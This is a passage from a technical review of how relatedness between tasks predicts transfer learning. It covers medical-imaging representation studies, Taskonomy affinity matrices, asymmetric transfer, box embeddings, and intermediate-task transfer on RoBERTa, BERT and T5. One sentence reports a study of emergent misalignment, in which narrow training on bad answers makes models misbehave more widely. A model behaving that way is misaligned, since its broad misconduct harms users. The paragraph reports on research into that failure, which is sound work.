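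Neyshabur and colleagues also compared activations with CKA. On chest X-rays, the similarity in an early stage was 0.82 between two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, and 0.001 between a fine-tuned network and one trained from scratch. The fine-tuned networks evidently inherited something in common. But their similarity to the pretrained network fell from 0.62 in the first layer to 0.05 in the last stage, so they had not simply kept its representations.

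Matsoukas and colleagues tried to measure the contribution of features directly, on five medical datasets and four architectures. They started training from pretrained weights, from random weights, and from random weights drawn with the same mean and variance as the pretrained weights in each layer, which preserves the scale of the weights but not the features. On skin lesions, a vision transformer (a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches) reached a recall of 0.576 from random weights, 0.607 from the rescaled random weights and 0.824 from the pretrained weights. Pretraining helped most on small datasets, on datasets that resemble ImageNet and in transformers, and in these cases most of the gain came from the pretrained features. They concluded that earlier doubts about reuse came from an isolated case, ResNet-like networks on a large dataset unlike ImageNet.

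The correlation they report between gain and reuse follows partly from how they define the two quantities. Let $W$, $S$ and $R$ be the performance from pretrained, rescaled and random weights. They measure gain as $W/R$ and reuse as $(W-S)/W$. Where $S$ is close to $R$, as it often is in their results, reuse is roughly $1 - R/W$, which has to rise with the gain. Their layer resets are better evidence of reuse. After fine-tuning, they reset one layer at a time to its initial weights and measured the drop in performance. In networks that started from pretrained weights, the drop was large for only a few layers, so most layers, when reset individually, still worked inside the fine-tuned network.

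Juodelyte, Jiménez-Sánchez and Cheplygina (2023) came to a different result in *Revisiting Hidden Representations in Transfer Learning for Medical Imaging*. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 on seven medical datasets, starting from ImageNet or from RadImageNet, a comparable collection of radiology images. They compared each layer before and after fine-tuning using canonical correlation analysis, which finds the combinations of neurons in two networks that correlate best and averages the correlations. If performance gains came from reusing features unchanged, datasets with larger gains should show higher similarity. They found no such relation in any layer.

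In *Pre-trained Models Succeed in Medical Imaging with Representation Similarity Degradation*, Zu, Xie and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three vision transformers on skin lesions, 20 times each. CKA with the pretrained model generally ended below 0.4 for two of them and below 0.45 for the third, yet one of the fine-tuned models reached 78.4% accuracy, against 67.8% for a network trained from scratch. Skin lesions gave the lowest similarity of their five datasets, and a few runs kept both similarity and accuracy high, so fine-tuning doesn't always lower similarity this much. On images of the colon, the best model with frozen pretrained layers, whose CKA is 1 by construction, reached 93.9% accuracy, compared with 99.5% for the best fully fine-tuned model.

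These findings can all hold because the studies measured different quantities. Neyshabur and Matsoukas varied the starting weights and measured how much performance depended on them, while Juodelyte and Zu measured how much the activations changed during fine-tuning. A network can benefit greatly from starting with pretrained weights and still reorganise most of its layers, which produces a large gain in performance but low similarity to the pretrained model. The relationship between accuracy and similarity also depends on which networks are compared. In *Exploring Representation Invariance in Finetuning* (2025), networks trained from scratch had both the lowest accuracy and the lowest similarity to the pretrained model. That association comes from including networks that never had the pretrained weights. It need not appear when comparing datasets under the same pretraining, as Juodelyte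 and colleagues did.

The medical results support the claim that on small datasets, and in transformers, much of the gain depends on what pretraining stored in the weights. They do not identify which components are responsible for the gain or show that those components still perform the same function as before fine-tuning.

### A perfect predictor of accuracy can fail on reuse

To see how this affects a relatedness score, suppose someone fine-tunes a model on four tasks and gets the invented values below. The reuse score is the share of the fine-tuned model's accuracy that the base model's circuit achieves on its own.

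| Task | Predictor | Accuracy (%) | Reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 95 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 92 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 85 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 80 | 0.8 |

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. For every pair of tasks, one checks whether both rankings put the same task ahead. With $C$ pairs in agreement, $D$ in disagreement and $n$ tasks,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

The predictor and accuracy order all six pairs of the four tasks the same way, so $\tau = 1$. The predictor and reuse agree only on tasks 2 and 3 and on tasks 2 and 4, so $\tau = (2-4)/6 = -1/3$. A paper that reported only the first $\tau$ would make the predictor look perfect, but someone using the predictor to find tasks that reuse pretrained mechanisms would start with task 1, which reuses them least.

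With so few tasks, the negative value means little, because if the reuse ranking were random, tau would be $-1/3$ or lower in 9 of the 24 possible orders. But even with a perfect correlation with accuracy, the correlation with reuse could have been anything from $-1$ to 1.

Numbers like these could easily arise, because accuracy depends on much besides reuse:

- **Task difficulty.** In the experiments by Juodelyte and colleagues, ResNet-50 trained from random weights scored 97.9 on chest X-rays and 64.3 on thyroid ultrasound (AUC times 100). Pretraining could add at most 2.1 points on the X-rays, however much the network reused.
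- **Dataset size.** With enough examples, a model can learn a good mechanism from nothing, as ResNet-50 did on 224,316 chest X-rays.
- **Label noise.** If a tenth of the test labels are wrong at random, a model that always gives the right answer scores about 90%.
- **Better-scaled initial weights.** The rescaled random weights gave the vision transformer three extra points on skin lesions without any pretrained feature. They don't always help, and ResNet-50 did slightly worse with them on the same data.

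Accuracy after fine-tuning also depends on the training recipe. In the image experiments of *An empirical study of task and feature correlations* (2025), accuracy rose with the correlation between the pretraining task and the new one, as a relatedness score should predict. It rose further when more of the pretrained layers could change, which makes it less certain that the model reused its pretrained mechanisms unchanged.

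### What accuracy on little data is worth

Those who treat accuracy as evidence of reuse can reply that these objections apply mainly when data is plentiful. Ten labelled examples are hardly enough for a model to learn a new mechanism, so if it does well after fine-tuning on them, it must be using something it already had.

Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, provide some evidence that accuracy after training on plenty of data can hide differences between pretrained networks. They trained pairs of image networks to nearly equal accuracy on a source task, giving one of each pair an extra objective that preserved distinctions later tasks would need. They then froze the networks and trained only a new decision rule on top. With 1 to 16 labelled examples per category, the networks with the extra objective scored 0.17 higher on tasks built from those distinctions. With all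 the training data, the advantage was 0.02, and its confidence interval included zero. On tasks that needed other distinctions, the ranking could reverse, so a good result with few examples on one task is weak evidence about another.

Freezing the network limits what this shows about fine-tuning, because a frozen network has to reuse its features. If all the weights can change, a few examples may still be enough to add a small wrapper. Low few-shot accuracy is even harder to interpret. When Meng and colleagues applied a different reversible transformation to each image's activations, the score fell from 0.41 to 0.02, and undoing the transformations restored it. This intervention is artificial, but it shows that a network can hold all the information a task needs in a form that a simple decision rule cannot use.

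Few-shot accuracy is a reasonable way to decide which models to examine first, provided the researcher subtracts the accuracy of the same architecture trained from random weights on the same examples. A large difference is good evidence that pretraining helped, but it gives little information about which attention heads were responsible.

Accuracy on inputs unlike the fine-tuning data can be more informative when the candidate mechanisms would give different answers, as they did for the letter counters of Jain and colleagues. Success on such inputs is less informative, because a newly built mechanism may generalise just as well. Agreement between two models' errors can also mislead. The ImageNet and RadImageNet networks of Juodelyte and colleagues made similar mistakes after fine-tuning, although their internal representations had moved further apart.

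## Transfer affinity matrices and the asymmetry of relatedness

Most relatedness scores are substitutes for an experiment that a researcher with enough computing time could run. The researcher would train a model on each source task, test each model on every target task, and record the results in an affinity matrix, with a row per source and a column per target. In some versions, researchers test the source-trained models on the target without further training. In others, they first train the models on a small set of target examples, so that a model with the right knowledge does not fail merely because it answers in the wrong format.

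### How Taskonomy builds a matrix

In *Taskonomy*, Zamir, Sax and colleagues (2018) built a transfer affinity matrix for 26 vision tasks, from detecting edges to classifying scenes. They labeled the same four million images of indoor scenes for every task, so that differences between images would not affect the comparison. Four tasks, such as solving jigsaw puzzles, served only as sources for transfer.

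They began by training one network per task, all with the same large encoder, which turns an image into a representation, and a smaller decoder, which turns the representation into the output. Next they trained a transfer function for each pair. They froze the source's encoder $E_s$ and trained a small new network $D_\theta$ to produce the target's output from its representation:

$$D_{s \to t} = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_I \left[ L_t\big(D_\theta(E_s(I)),\, f_t(I)\big) \right]$$

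Here $I$ is an image, $f_t(I)$ is its correct label for the target task, and $L_t$ is the target task's loss. The new network has only two layers and trains on at most 16,000 images. With a large network and plenty of data, almost any representation would work, including the raw image, and we would learn little about the source. Zamir and colleagues also trained transfer functions that read several sources at once.

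The losses from these transfers are not suitable as matrix entries without adjustment. Errors in estimated distance and errors in scene labels have different units, so a loss of 0.1 may be excellent for one target and useless for another. Rescaling each target's losses to run from 0 to 1 does not make them comparable, because output quality may improve quickly over one part of the range and hardly at all over another.

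Zamir and colleagues therefore used only the order of the results. For a given target, they divided the share of test images on which source $i$ did better than source $j$ by the share on which it did worse. Suppose source A beats B on 80% of images, B beats C on two thirds and A beats C on eight ninths. The ratios are 4, 2 and 8, which are consistent with one another since 4 × 2 = 8. Each source's score is its entry in the principal eigenvector of the table of ratios, scaled so that the entries sum to one. Here the scores are 0.73 for A, 0.18 for B and 0.09 for C. Real ratios are rarely this consistent, and the eigenvector then gives a compromise between them.

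This normalisation removes the absolute scale of the benefit. Because every column sums to one, a target that no source helps can look the same as a target that all sources help equally. Each entry is a source's share relative to the other sources, so adding another source changes it. To recover the missing scale, Zamir and colleagues also report how often a transfer beats a network trained from scratch on the same small dataset.

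The last step selects which tasks to label and train in full, given a budget. An integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables can only be 0 or 1, picks transfers $i$ so as to maximise

$$\sum_i r_{t(i)}\, p_i\, x_i$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if the plan uses transfer $i$, $p_i$ is its normalised score and $r_{t(i)}$ is the importance of its target. Each target must receive exactly one transfer, the plan must pay for every source it uses, and the total cost must stay within the budget.

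For a set of ten tasks, the resulting plan used about two thirds fewer labelled examples and performed nearly as well. The plans also beat randomly chosen ones by a wide margin. The ranking of sources held up on other data, with rank correlations of 0.86 for scene classification on a separate dataset and 0.82 for object classification on ImageNet.

These results predict performance well, but freezing the source encoder forces reuse, as in Wang and colleagues' definition of transferability. A high entry means a small network can easily extract the target's answer from the source's features. It does not show whether fine-tuning would have kept those features.

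### Why relatedness has a direction

Zamir and colleagues found that transfer worked better from surface normals (the direction each surface faces) to depth than from depth to normals. They had expected a network trained to estimate depth to transfer well to normals, since normals can be calculated from depth by taking derivatives.

An invented example shows why the direction of transfer matters. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a language model separately on word problems, plain addition and box tracking, and records how many percentage points each run adds to accuracy on each of the three tasks.

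| Trained on | Word problems | Addition | Box tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | +30 | +18 | +4 |
| Addition | +3 | +25 | 0 |
| Box tracking | +2 | −1 | +20 |

Training on word problems raises addition scores by 18 points, because word problems require addition as well as reading. Training on addition raises word problem scores by only 3 points, because the model still can't identify which numbers to add.

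The cosine similarity of two vectors, $u \cdot v / (\lVert u \rVert \lVert v \rVert)$, stays the same when $u$ and $v$ change places. Like any symmetric score, it gives each pair of tasks a single number. To see how much this loses, split the matrix $A$ into two parts, where $A^\top$ is $A$ with rows and columns exchanged:

$$A = \frac{A + A^\top}{2} + \frac{A - A^\top}{2}$$

A symmetric score can at best match the average of the transfer gains in the two directions. Training on addition improves word problems by 3 points, and training on word problems improves addition by 18. The average, 10.5, overestimates the first gain and underestimates the second, each by 7.5 points.

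For every target in this table, a symmetric score would still rank the other two tasks correctly as sources. No symmetric score can do so when the best source for A is B, the best for B is C and the best for C is A. Such a score $s$ would need $s(A,B) > s(A,C)$, $s(B,C) > s(A,B)$ and $s(A,C) > s(B,C)$, which is a contradiction.

Transfer between tasks can be asymmetric in language models. Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A helps B while B hurts A*, generated eight types of exercise from the same neuroscience papers, so that the types differed mainly in what they asked. They fine-tuned models on mixtures of 6,000 examples and estimated the effect of replacing an average type with a given one. On Qwen3-32B, definitions raised accuracy on multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts, by 5.3 points, while multi-hop questions lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.2 points. The effects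 in the two directions differed reliably in 14 of the 28 pairs and had opposite signs in 3. Results on a Mistral model were similar (13 and 4). In the remaining pairs, the two effects may be equal, or the experiment may have been too noisy to separate them.

Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025), in *Donors and Recipients*, fine-tuned nine open models on each of 44 combinations of four benchmarks and eleven languages. TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, was the strongest source for the other benchmarks and also the target most easily harmed. Hindi and Bengali gained less from training in other languages than those languages gained from them. Training in English helped Bengali more than training in Hindi did, although Hindi is more closely related to Bengali.

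### Tasks as boxes

Daroya, Sun and Maji (2024), in *TASK2BOX*, represent each task as a box in a space of a few dimensions. The relation between tasks $i$ and $j$ is the share of box $z_i$ that lies inside box $z_j$:

$$d(z_i, z_j) = \frac{\mathrm{vol}(z_i \cap z_j)}{\mathrm{vol}(z_i)}$$

In one example, the box for images of the dog family lies entirely inside the box for mammals and takes up a tenth of it. The score is 1 from dogs to mammals and 0.1 from mammals to dogs. For transfer, $z_i$ is the target and $z_j$ the source, so a good source's box encloses its target's box. A small neural network computes each task's box from a description of the task, such as the average embedding of its images and labels. The network is trained to make the overlaps between boxes match known relations between tasks.

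Daroya and colleagues tested whether the boxes could recover which of 838 biological image datasets contain which others. They measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted containments that are correct with the share of true containments found. Five-dimensional boxes scored 85% on unseen pairs of familiar datasets and 74% on pairs involving a new dataset. The best ordinary classifier scored 61% and 45%. An asymmetric variant of cosine similarity, borrowed from Task2Vec (a method that embeds tasks by their Fisher information), stayed below 12%.

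On the Taskonomy matrix, the same kind of boxes predicted missing entries between familiar tasks with a rank correlation of 0.94. For tasks left out of training, the best boxes reached 0.48, with a standard deviation of 0.24, and a simple linear model reached 0.40. Only three tasks were new, so the second comparison is weak, but it suggests that the boxes are better at filling gaps in a matrix than at placing an unmeasured task.

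The geometry also limits which asymmetries a box can express. The intersection is the same in both directions, so for overlapping boxes

$$\frac{d(z_i, z_j)}{d(z_j, z_i)} = \frac{\mathrm{vol}(z_j)}{\mathrm{vol}(z_i)}$$

and the bigger box is always the better source. Boxes therefore cannot represent three tasks where A helps B more than B helps A, B helps C more than the reverse, and C helps A more than the reverse. Nor can an overlap be negative, so the harm that multi-hop questions do to definitions has no counterpart.

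### Task inclusion and statistical deficiency

Fosse, Béchet and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Deficiency for Task Inclusion Estimation*, start from a definition instead of a shape. Roughly, task $U$ includes task $V$ if learning $U$ provides information about $V$. They compare tasks on the same input texts, so that the tasks differ only in the answers. For each task they fine-tune a model and collect its embeddings of the texts, $Z_U$ and $Z_V$. With $Y_V$ the answers to $V$, the deficiency of $U$ for $V$ is

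$$\delta(U \to V) = \inf_M \left\lVert M \circ P_{Z_U \mid Y_V} - P_{Z_V \mid Y_V} \right\rVert_{\mathrm{TV}}$$

$M$ is any transformation of the embeddings, possibly random. The norm is the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The deficiency measures how closely someone could imitate the embeddings of $V$'s model using only those of $U$'s model. If it is below $\varepsilon$, then for any bounded loss function, predicting $V$'s answers from $Z_U$ gives a loss at most $\varepsilon$ higher than predicting them from $Z_V$.

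Nobody can compute this for a large model, so Fosse and colleagues substitute a quantity called information sufficiency:

$$\mathcal{I}_S(Z_U \to Z_V) = \hat h(Z_V) - \hat h(Z_V \mid Z_U)$$

Here $\hat h$ estimates entropy, or uncertainty, so the formula measures how much knowing $Z_U$ reduces uncertainty about $Z_V$. They conclude that $U$ includes $V$ if the value from $U$ to $V$ is at least as large as the value from $V$ to $U$.

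With exact entropies, the formula for this substitute gives the mutual information of the two sets of embeddings, which is the same in both directions. Any asymmetry must therefore come from the estimator, which fits a limited family of distributions and may fit better in one direction. That difference may still reflect how simply one representation follows from the other, but it is not the deficiency.

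In a synthetic test, Fosse and colleagues fine-tuned a small transformer to check whether a given character matched the first character of a string, whether another matched the last, or both at once. The combined task includes the other two. As expected, the combined-task model was more informative about the first-character task (0.188) than the last-character model was (0.123). But the first-character model was even more informative about the combined task (0.236), so the rule gets the direction of inclusion wrong. Fosse and colleagues attribute this to the higher entropy of the combined task's embeddings, which have to distinguish four answers instead of two.

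Fosse and colleagues fine-tuned two base models and their instruction-tuned versions on five language tasks over the same news documents. In all four models, summarisation was the most informative about the other tasks, followed by coreference resolution (finding phrases that refer to the same thing). Linguists would expect both findings, although the order of the three simpler tasks varied between models. The scores for how informative each task was about the others correlated weakly with the results of testing each model on the other tasks. Kendall's tau was between 0.29 and 0.43 with one measure of text similarity, and between −0.03 and 0.23 with another. They attribute this to the tasks' different output formats, which means a model can have information about a task even when the entry in an ordinary affinity matrix is low.

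### Transfer in vision-language models

Sachdeva, Uppal and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision-Language Models*, measured a task transfer matrix for models that answer questions about images. They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen-2.5-VL models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters on 13 perception tasks, one at a time, such as counting objects or judging which of two points is closer. They then tested each fine-tuned model on all 13 tasks without further training, and repeated everything with four random seeds.

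All 13 targets are scored by accuracy, but a gain of three points means more at 90% than at 40%. Sachdeva and colleagues divide the gain by the room left for improvement, and call the result the Perfection Gap Factor:

$$\mu_{i \to j} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_j(\text{tuned on } i) - \mathrm{Acc}_j(\text{base})}{U_j - \mathrm{Acc}_j(\text{base})}$$

where $U_j$ is the best possible accuracy, usually set to 100 (a tiny constant prevents division by zero). A rise from 90 to 93 scores 0.30, while a rise from 40 to 50 scores only 0.17. The scale is lopsided, because a gain can never exceed 1 but a drop from 98 to 97 already scores −0.5. On a test with 200 questions, the lowest possible value is −199. One target near the ceiling can therefore dominate an average, and Sachdeva and colleagues average gains and losses separately.

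Gains grew with model size, while losses showed no consistent trend. In the 32-billion-parameter model, training on any one of nine tasks helped all the others, while the largest such group in the smaller models had three or four tasks. The same model also had a group of four tasks that all harmed one another. Many pairs of tasks therefore have transfer of the same sign in both directions, though not necessarily of the same size. Other tasks stood out as either sources or targets of transfer. Training on semantic correspondence, which involves matching points in two images, helped other tasks more than average at every model size. Relative depth readily gained from training on other tasks, whereas synthetic image detection tended to lose.

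Some tasks may look like strong sources partly because they received more training. Training for semantic correspondence made five passes through 36,000 examples, while training for synthetic image detection lasted 100 steps. In the smallest model, average transfer rose steadily with the number of steps, though the pattern across tasks stayed much the same.

In an experiment they describe as preliminary, Sachdeva and colleagues also used the matrix to choose training data for target tasks whose own data they withheld. For the 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning on the chosen mixtures worked better than fine-tuning on random ones, and on two tasks it worked better than fine-tuning on the target task's own data.

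### Cost, noise and what an entry leaves out

Filling an $n \times n$ affinity matrix by testing the source models directly takes $n$ training runs and $n^2$ evaluations. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) reports such a matrix for 309 tasks, with 95,481 evaluations that took about 128 hours on a single modern chip. Adapting a model separately for every pair takes far more computing. Taskonomy's roughly 3,000 transfer functions took 47,886 GPU hours, though on older hardware. The 309-task project averaged the two directions of each pair, which discards the measured asymmetry.

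That project trained one model per task, so its matrix cannot show how much an entry would change with another random seed. Without repeats, a small difference between two directions may be noise, since noise alone makes a symmetric matrix look asymmetric. Repeats take a lot of compute. Dymkiewicz and colleagues used three seeds for each combination of their 44 sources and nine models, which makes 1,188 fine-tuning runs.

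Siboni and Rostami needed fewer runs because they trained on mixtures, so each run provided evidence about several sources. On Qwen3-32B, a map fitted to 24 randomly chosen runs kept 96% of the full map's gain in predictive accuracy. Maps fitted on Qwen3-32B and the Mistral model agreed closely (correlation 0.88), so a team could measure transfer on one model and apply the result to another. But two networks with different weights can have nearly the same map, so the map can't be used to identify which heads either network uses.

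Transfer matrices in safety research can also fit more than one explanation. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) uses them to study emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad answers makes a model misbehave more widely. In three models, the misbehaviour carried over well to new subject areas within the same task but weakened when the task changed. This could reflect a mechanism tied to each task or a learned style of answering that the other tasks do not call for.

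In the invented table, the 18-point gain on addition from word problems could come from reused heads, a new adding mechanism, or learning to finish with a bare number. The same ambiguity applies to the results of Sachdeva and colleagues, because all 13 of their tasks are multiple-choice and some of the shared gain could come from practice with the format. They compared the weight updates from different tasks but left interpreting the representations to future work.

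## Intermediate-task transfer and the failure of intuitive similarity

Researchers working on language tasks often measure transfer with a second round of training. They fine-tune the base model on a source task, fine-tune the result on the target task, and compare it with a copy of the base model that they fine-tuned on the target alone. This is called intermediate-task transfer. Some studies report the transfer gain as a fraction of the target score without the source, $p_t$. If $p_{s \to t}$ is the score with the source, this relative gain is

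$$g_{s \to t} = \frac{p_{s \to t} - p_t}{p_t}$$

Choosing a source task because it intuitively resembles the target often failed in experiments on older and fairly small language models. An example of this approach is choosing a question-answering task for a question-answering target. The reasons for the failures are still partly unclear.

### RoBERTa and the 25 probing tasks

In *Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding*, Pruksachatkun, Phang and colleagues (2020) paired 11 source tasks with 10 target tasks and tested all 110 pairs three times on RoBERTa-Large, a model pretrained to fill in masked words. The source tasks included question answering, grammatical tagging, sentiment in film reviews, and natural language inference (or entailment), which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

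Cosmos QA and SocialIQA have similar task descriptions, since both ask multiple-choice commonsense questions, but they had opposite effects as source tasks. Cosmos QA, which asks about causes and effects in blog posts, was the best source and raised target scores by 2.6 points on average. SocialIQA lowered them by 7.9 points on average. On MultiRC, a reading comprehension test where the baseline scored 47.4, Cosmos QA raised the score by 10.1 points and SocialIQA lowered it by 10.6.

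Two of the targets were also sources, so the experiment includes pairs in which the source and target are the same task. Training on CommonsenseQA twice, with the optimiser reset in between, gave a score 1.6 points lower than training on it once. For Cosmos QA, the score was 0.4 points lower.

To find out why some sources helped, Pruksachatkun and colleagues fine-tuned copies of each source-trained model on 25 probing tasks. Each probe targets one narrow skill, such as tagging parts of speech or finding phrases that refer to the same thing. They then correlated probe scores with target scores. Sources that improved many probe scores also tended to improve target scores, but most probes of grammar and sentence form did not correlate with the targets. Probes of meaning correlated better, but with so many targets that no particular skill stood out.

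Three of the sentence-level probes did correlate strongly. They require the model to detect whether a sentence has been altered, for instance by swapping two neighbouring words. These probes most resemble RoBERTa's pretraining, and for two of them the correlation came almost entirely from source tasks that hurt performance on the target task. Pruksachatkun and colleagues conjecture that bad source tasks make the model forget some of what it learned in pretraining, and that a good source task mainly needs to avoid this.

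The probes could miss much of the harm a source task did. CCG, a grammatical tagging task, was the worst source on average and lowered target-task scores by 9.9 points, yet the model's probing scores for part-of-speech tagging and coreference stayed within 0.3 points of the baseline. The model's score for spotting a replaced word fell by 3.6 points, which fits the forgetting conjecture. The probes involved further training, so a high score shows that the model can readily learn a skill, not necessarily that the source taught it.

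### Thirty-three tasks on BERT

Vu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring and Predicting Transferability across NLP Tasks*, ran a larger experiment on BERT-Base, a model with 110 million parameters. They used 33 tasks, 11 each from classification or regression, question answering, and sequence labelling, where the model labels every word. They tested every pairing of a source task with a target task in three data regimes, 3,267 combinations in all. In the first regime both tasks had all their training data, in the second the target had only 1,000 examples, and in the third both had 1,000. They repeated each run with limited data 20 times.

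Transfer helped most when target data was scarce. The best source from the target's own class raised the target's score by 5.4% on average with full data, and by 47.0% when only the target data was limited. The best source was picked after the fact, so these figures are an upper limit on what a method for choosing sources could achieve.

Some of the best source tasks looked nothing like their targets. DROP and SQuAD-1 both consist of questions about Wikipedia passages, and DROP's questions require counting and comparing facts. With 1,000 DROP examples, BERT reached an F1 of 19.4 without a source task, 16.8 after training on SQuAD-1, and 60.0 after training on part-of-speech tagging of web text.

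SciTail is an entailment task built from science exams. When source and target each had 1,000 examples, the baseline score on SciTail was 64.1. Training first on MNLI, another entailment task, raised it to 69.8, while training first on STS-B, a sentence-similarity task, raised it to 79.3. STS-B was the best source for six of the eleven classification and regression targets in this setting.

Similarity predicted transfer well when the tasks were near duplicates. With 1,000 target examples, fine-tuning first on SQuAD-2, an extension of SQuAD-1, raised the SQuAD-1 score from 26.8 to 86.5. The best source for a target is often neither a near duplicate nor a very different task. Vu and colleagues built task embeddings from Fisher information to predict the best source.

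### Thirteen sources, ten targets and three seeds

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effectiveness and Consistency of Task Selection in Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning*, tested 130 pairs of tasks (13 source tasks and 10 target tasks) on T5-base, with three random seeds each. They froze the model and trained only a soft prompt, which is 100 vectors placed before the input. They trained the prompt on the source task first, then used it as the starting point for the target task's prompt.

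Results varied most for targets with little training data. COPA, which asks for the cause or effect of an event, has 400 training examples, and CB, an entailment task, has 250. Relative gains on these two tasks ranged from about +25% to −15%. For targets with around 5,000 examples or more, the gains shrank towards zero.

Lin and colleagues compared four ways of choosing a source: at random, by the size of its dataset, by the similarity of the two tasks' texts, and by the cosine similarity of their trained prompts. They scored each method's ranking of the sources with normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG). If $r_i$ is the target score after training on the source in position $i$, then

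$$\mathrm{DCG} = \sum_i \frac{2^{r_i} - 1}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

and nDCG divides this by the DCG of the true ranking, so that a perfect ranking scores 1, or 100%. Each additional point of target accuracy doubles a source's weight, so the score depends mostly on where the best few sources land.

| Method | nDCG (%) | Gain from its first choice (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.9 | 0.38 |
| Dataset size | 78.0 | 0.52 |
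| Text similarity (better of two encoders) | 79.3 | 0.72 |
| Prompt similarity | 81.9 | 0.91 |

A variant that matches the prompts vector by vector reached 82.5%. Random ranking does well partly because the sources differ by about a point or less on half the targets. Choosing the best source for every target in hindsight would have gained about 1.8 points on average, so prompt similarity captured roughly half of the possible gain. COPA and CB account for about two thirds of the 1.8 points.

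### Dataset size and shared text

Larger source datasets did not always help more in the RoBERTa experiment. A set of 364,000 question pairs from Quora (QQP) lowered target-task scores by 7.1 points on average, while CommonsenseQA, the smallest source with fewer than 10,000 examples, gave the third-largest gain. Pruksachatkun and colleagues also varied the amount of data for five sources and found no consistent effect.

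The size of the source dataset mattered more in the BERT experiment when data was plentiful. The two largest entailment datasets were the best sources for seven of the eleven classification and regression targets with full data, but for only four when the target had 1,000 examples, and two when both source and target had 1,000. Size therefore explains some of the success of large sources, but not why a small, dissimilar source can beat a similar one of the same size.

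Text overlap is another possible predictor of transfer. Vu and colleagues tested it by ranking sources on how close their average text representations were to the target's, ignoring the labels. With full data, the source that transferred best had an average rank of 6.8 out of 32 for question-answering targets and 13.1 for classification and regression targets, compared with 16.5 for a random order. Overlap helps for question answering, where many datasets draw on Wikipedia, but much less for classification and regression.

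A source task may not help even when it uses the same text as the target, as SQuAD-1 and DROP show. A source that uses different text can also help more than one that uses the same text. When target data was limited, the best source for part-of-speech tagging on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed text, was semantic tagging on a different corpus. It raised the score from 85.1 to 92.6, while the best source from the Penn Treebank reached 89.8.

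### Weak baselines and collapsed runs

A large gain may only mean that the model did badly without a source. The three studies share some pairs of tasks, so they can be roughly compared. RTE is a small entailment test, and BoolQ is a set of yes/no questions about a passage. The first row for each target gives the score without a source, and the other rows give the change in points, using all the target's training data.

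| Source and target | BERT-Base | RoBERTa-Large | T5-base, prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE, no source | 60.6 | 83.5 | 79.7 |
| MNLI → RTE | +17.0 | +3.1 | −1.2 |
| Film-review sentiment → RTE | −4.6 | +2.6 | −1.2 |
| QQP → RTE | +1.1 | −2.4 | +0.5 |
| BoolQ, no source | 65.7 | 86.6 | 78.7 |
| MNLI → BoolQ | +4.1 | +1.4 | −0.3 |

MNLI and RTE are both entailment tasks, and training on MNLI first improved RTE results most for the model with the weakest baseline. The training methods also differed, so the baseline may not be the whole explanation. A relatedness score that depends only on the two datasets would be the same for all three models, so it could not predict these differences.

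The baselines also change the interpretation of the DROP result. When Vu and colleagues fine-tuned all of BERT on the full DROP training set, it scored 22.4, but when they froze BERT and trained only an output layer, it scored 54.1. The part-of-speech source brought no gain with full DROP data (22.0) and nearly halved the score on SQuAD-1 with 1,000 examples, from 26.8 to 14.2, which should not happen if that source improved reading comprehension.

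Vu and colleagues trained only on DROP questions whose answer is a span of the passage, but tested on all DROP questions. The tagging-trained model may have scored 60.0 by giving a default answer that earns credit on the questions without span answers. Nobody tested this explanation, but it fits the scores better than a shared skill does. Something similar probably happened on BoolQ, where the score with 1,000 examples was 62.2 after every source task, which is what a model would score by always giving the more common answer.

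Relative gains further exaggerate improvements over weak baselines. With 1,000 examples each for source and target, classification and regression targets gained 37.3% on average from their best question-answering source and only 23.7% from their best classification or regression source. This gap is not clear evidence against choosing sources by similarity, because three targets with low baselines supply about 29 of the 37.3 points. On one of them, a rise from 4.7 to 8.6 counts as a gain of 83%.

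Harm from similar source tasks can also be misleading. Pruksachatkun and colleagues found that some runs did no better than chance, and that this happened more often after training on SocialIQA or QQP. After QQP, the part-of-speech probe's average score over three runs fell from 98.1 to 0.7, so all three must have failed. Their averages include such runs. SocialIQA may therefore be a bad source because it leaves the model in a state from which further training often fails, even if its questions exercise the right skills.

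### Shared reasoning steps

Pruksachatkun and colleagues observe that sources requiring complex reasoning and inference tended to work best. That description fits Cosmos QA, HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of a story) and MNLI, but it fits SocialIQA equally well. None of the 25 probes measures a reasoning step such as inferring a cause, so the experiment could not show whether the good sources shared such a step with their targets.

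Vu and colleagues suggest that complexity may matter, and that predicting a number, as in STS-B, may prepare a model better than choosing a category. They did not test this by using the same sentence pairs for both regression and classification. The hypothesis also does not explain the question-answering results, where NewsQA replaced SQuAD-2 as the source that was most often best once every source had 1,000 examples.

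Explanations like these start from how a person would solve the task. A model trained on SciTail may instead learn that a hypothesis usually follows from the premise if they share many words, and then practice at judging sentence similarity would be good preparation. We would need to know which method the fine-tuned model uses before deciding whether two tasks share a step.

### Noise between seeds

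On COPA, the best source task differed in each of the three runs by Lin and colleagues. It was a question-answering task with the first seed, a sentence-similarity task with the second and paraphrase detection with the third, with relative gains of 7.7%, 16.9% and 26.8%. These percentages imply scores of 70, 69 and 71 with the best source and 65, 59 and 56 without one, so most of the apparent variation in gain comes from the baseline.

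COPA's development set has only 100 questions, so a few lucky answers can change which of 13 source tasks ranks first. Averaged over the seeds, two question-answering tasks and one sentence-similarity task tie for the best score at 68.0. Lin and colleagues conclude that task type is generally uncorrelated with transfer performance, but their main evidence is lists of the top three sources for each seed, and these rankings partly reflect noise.

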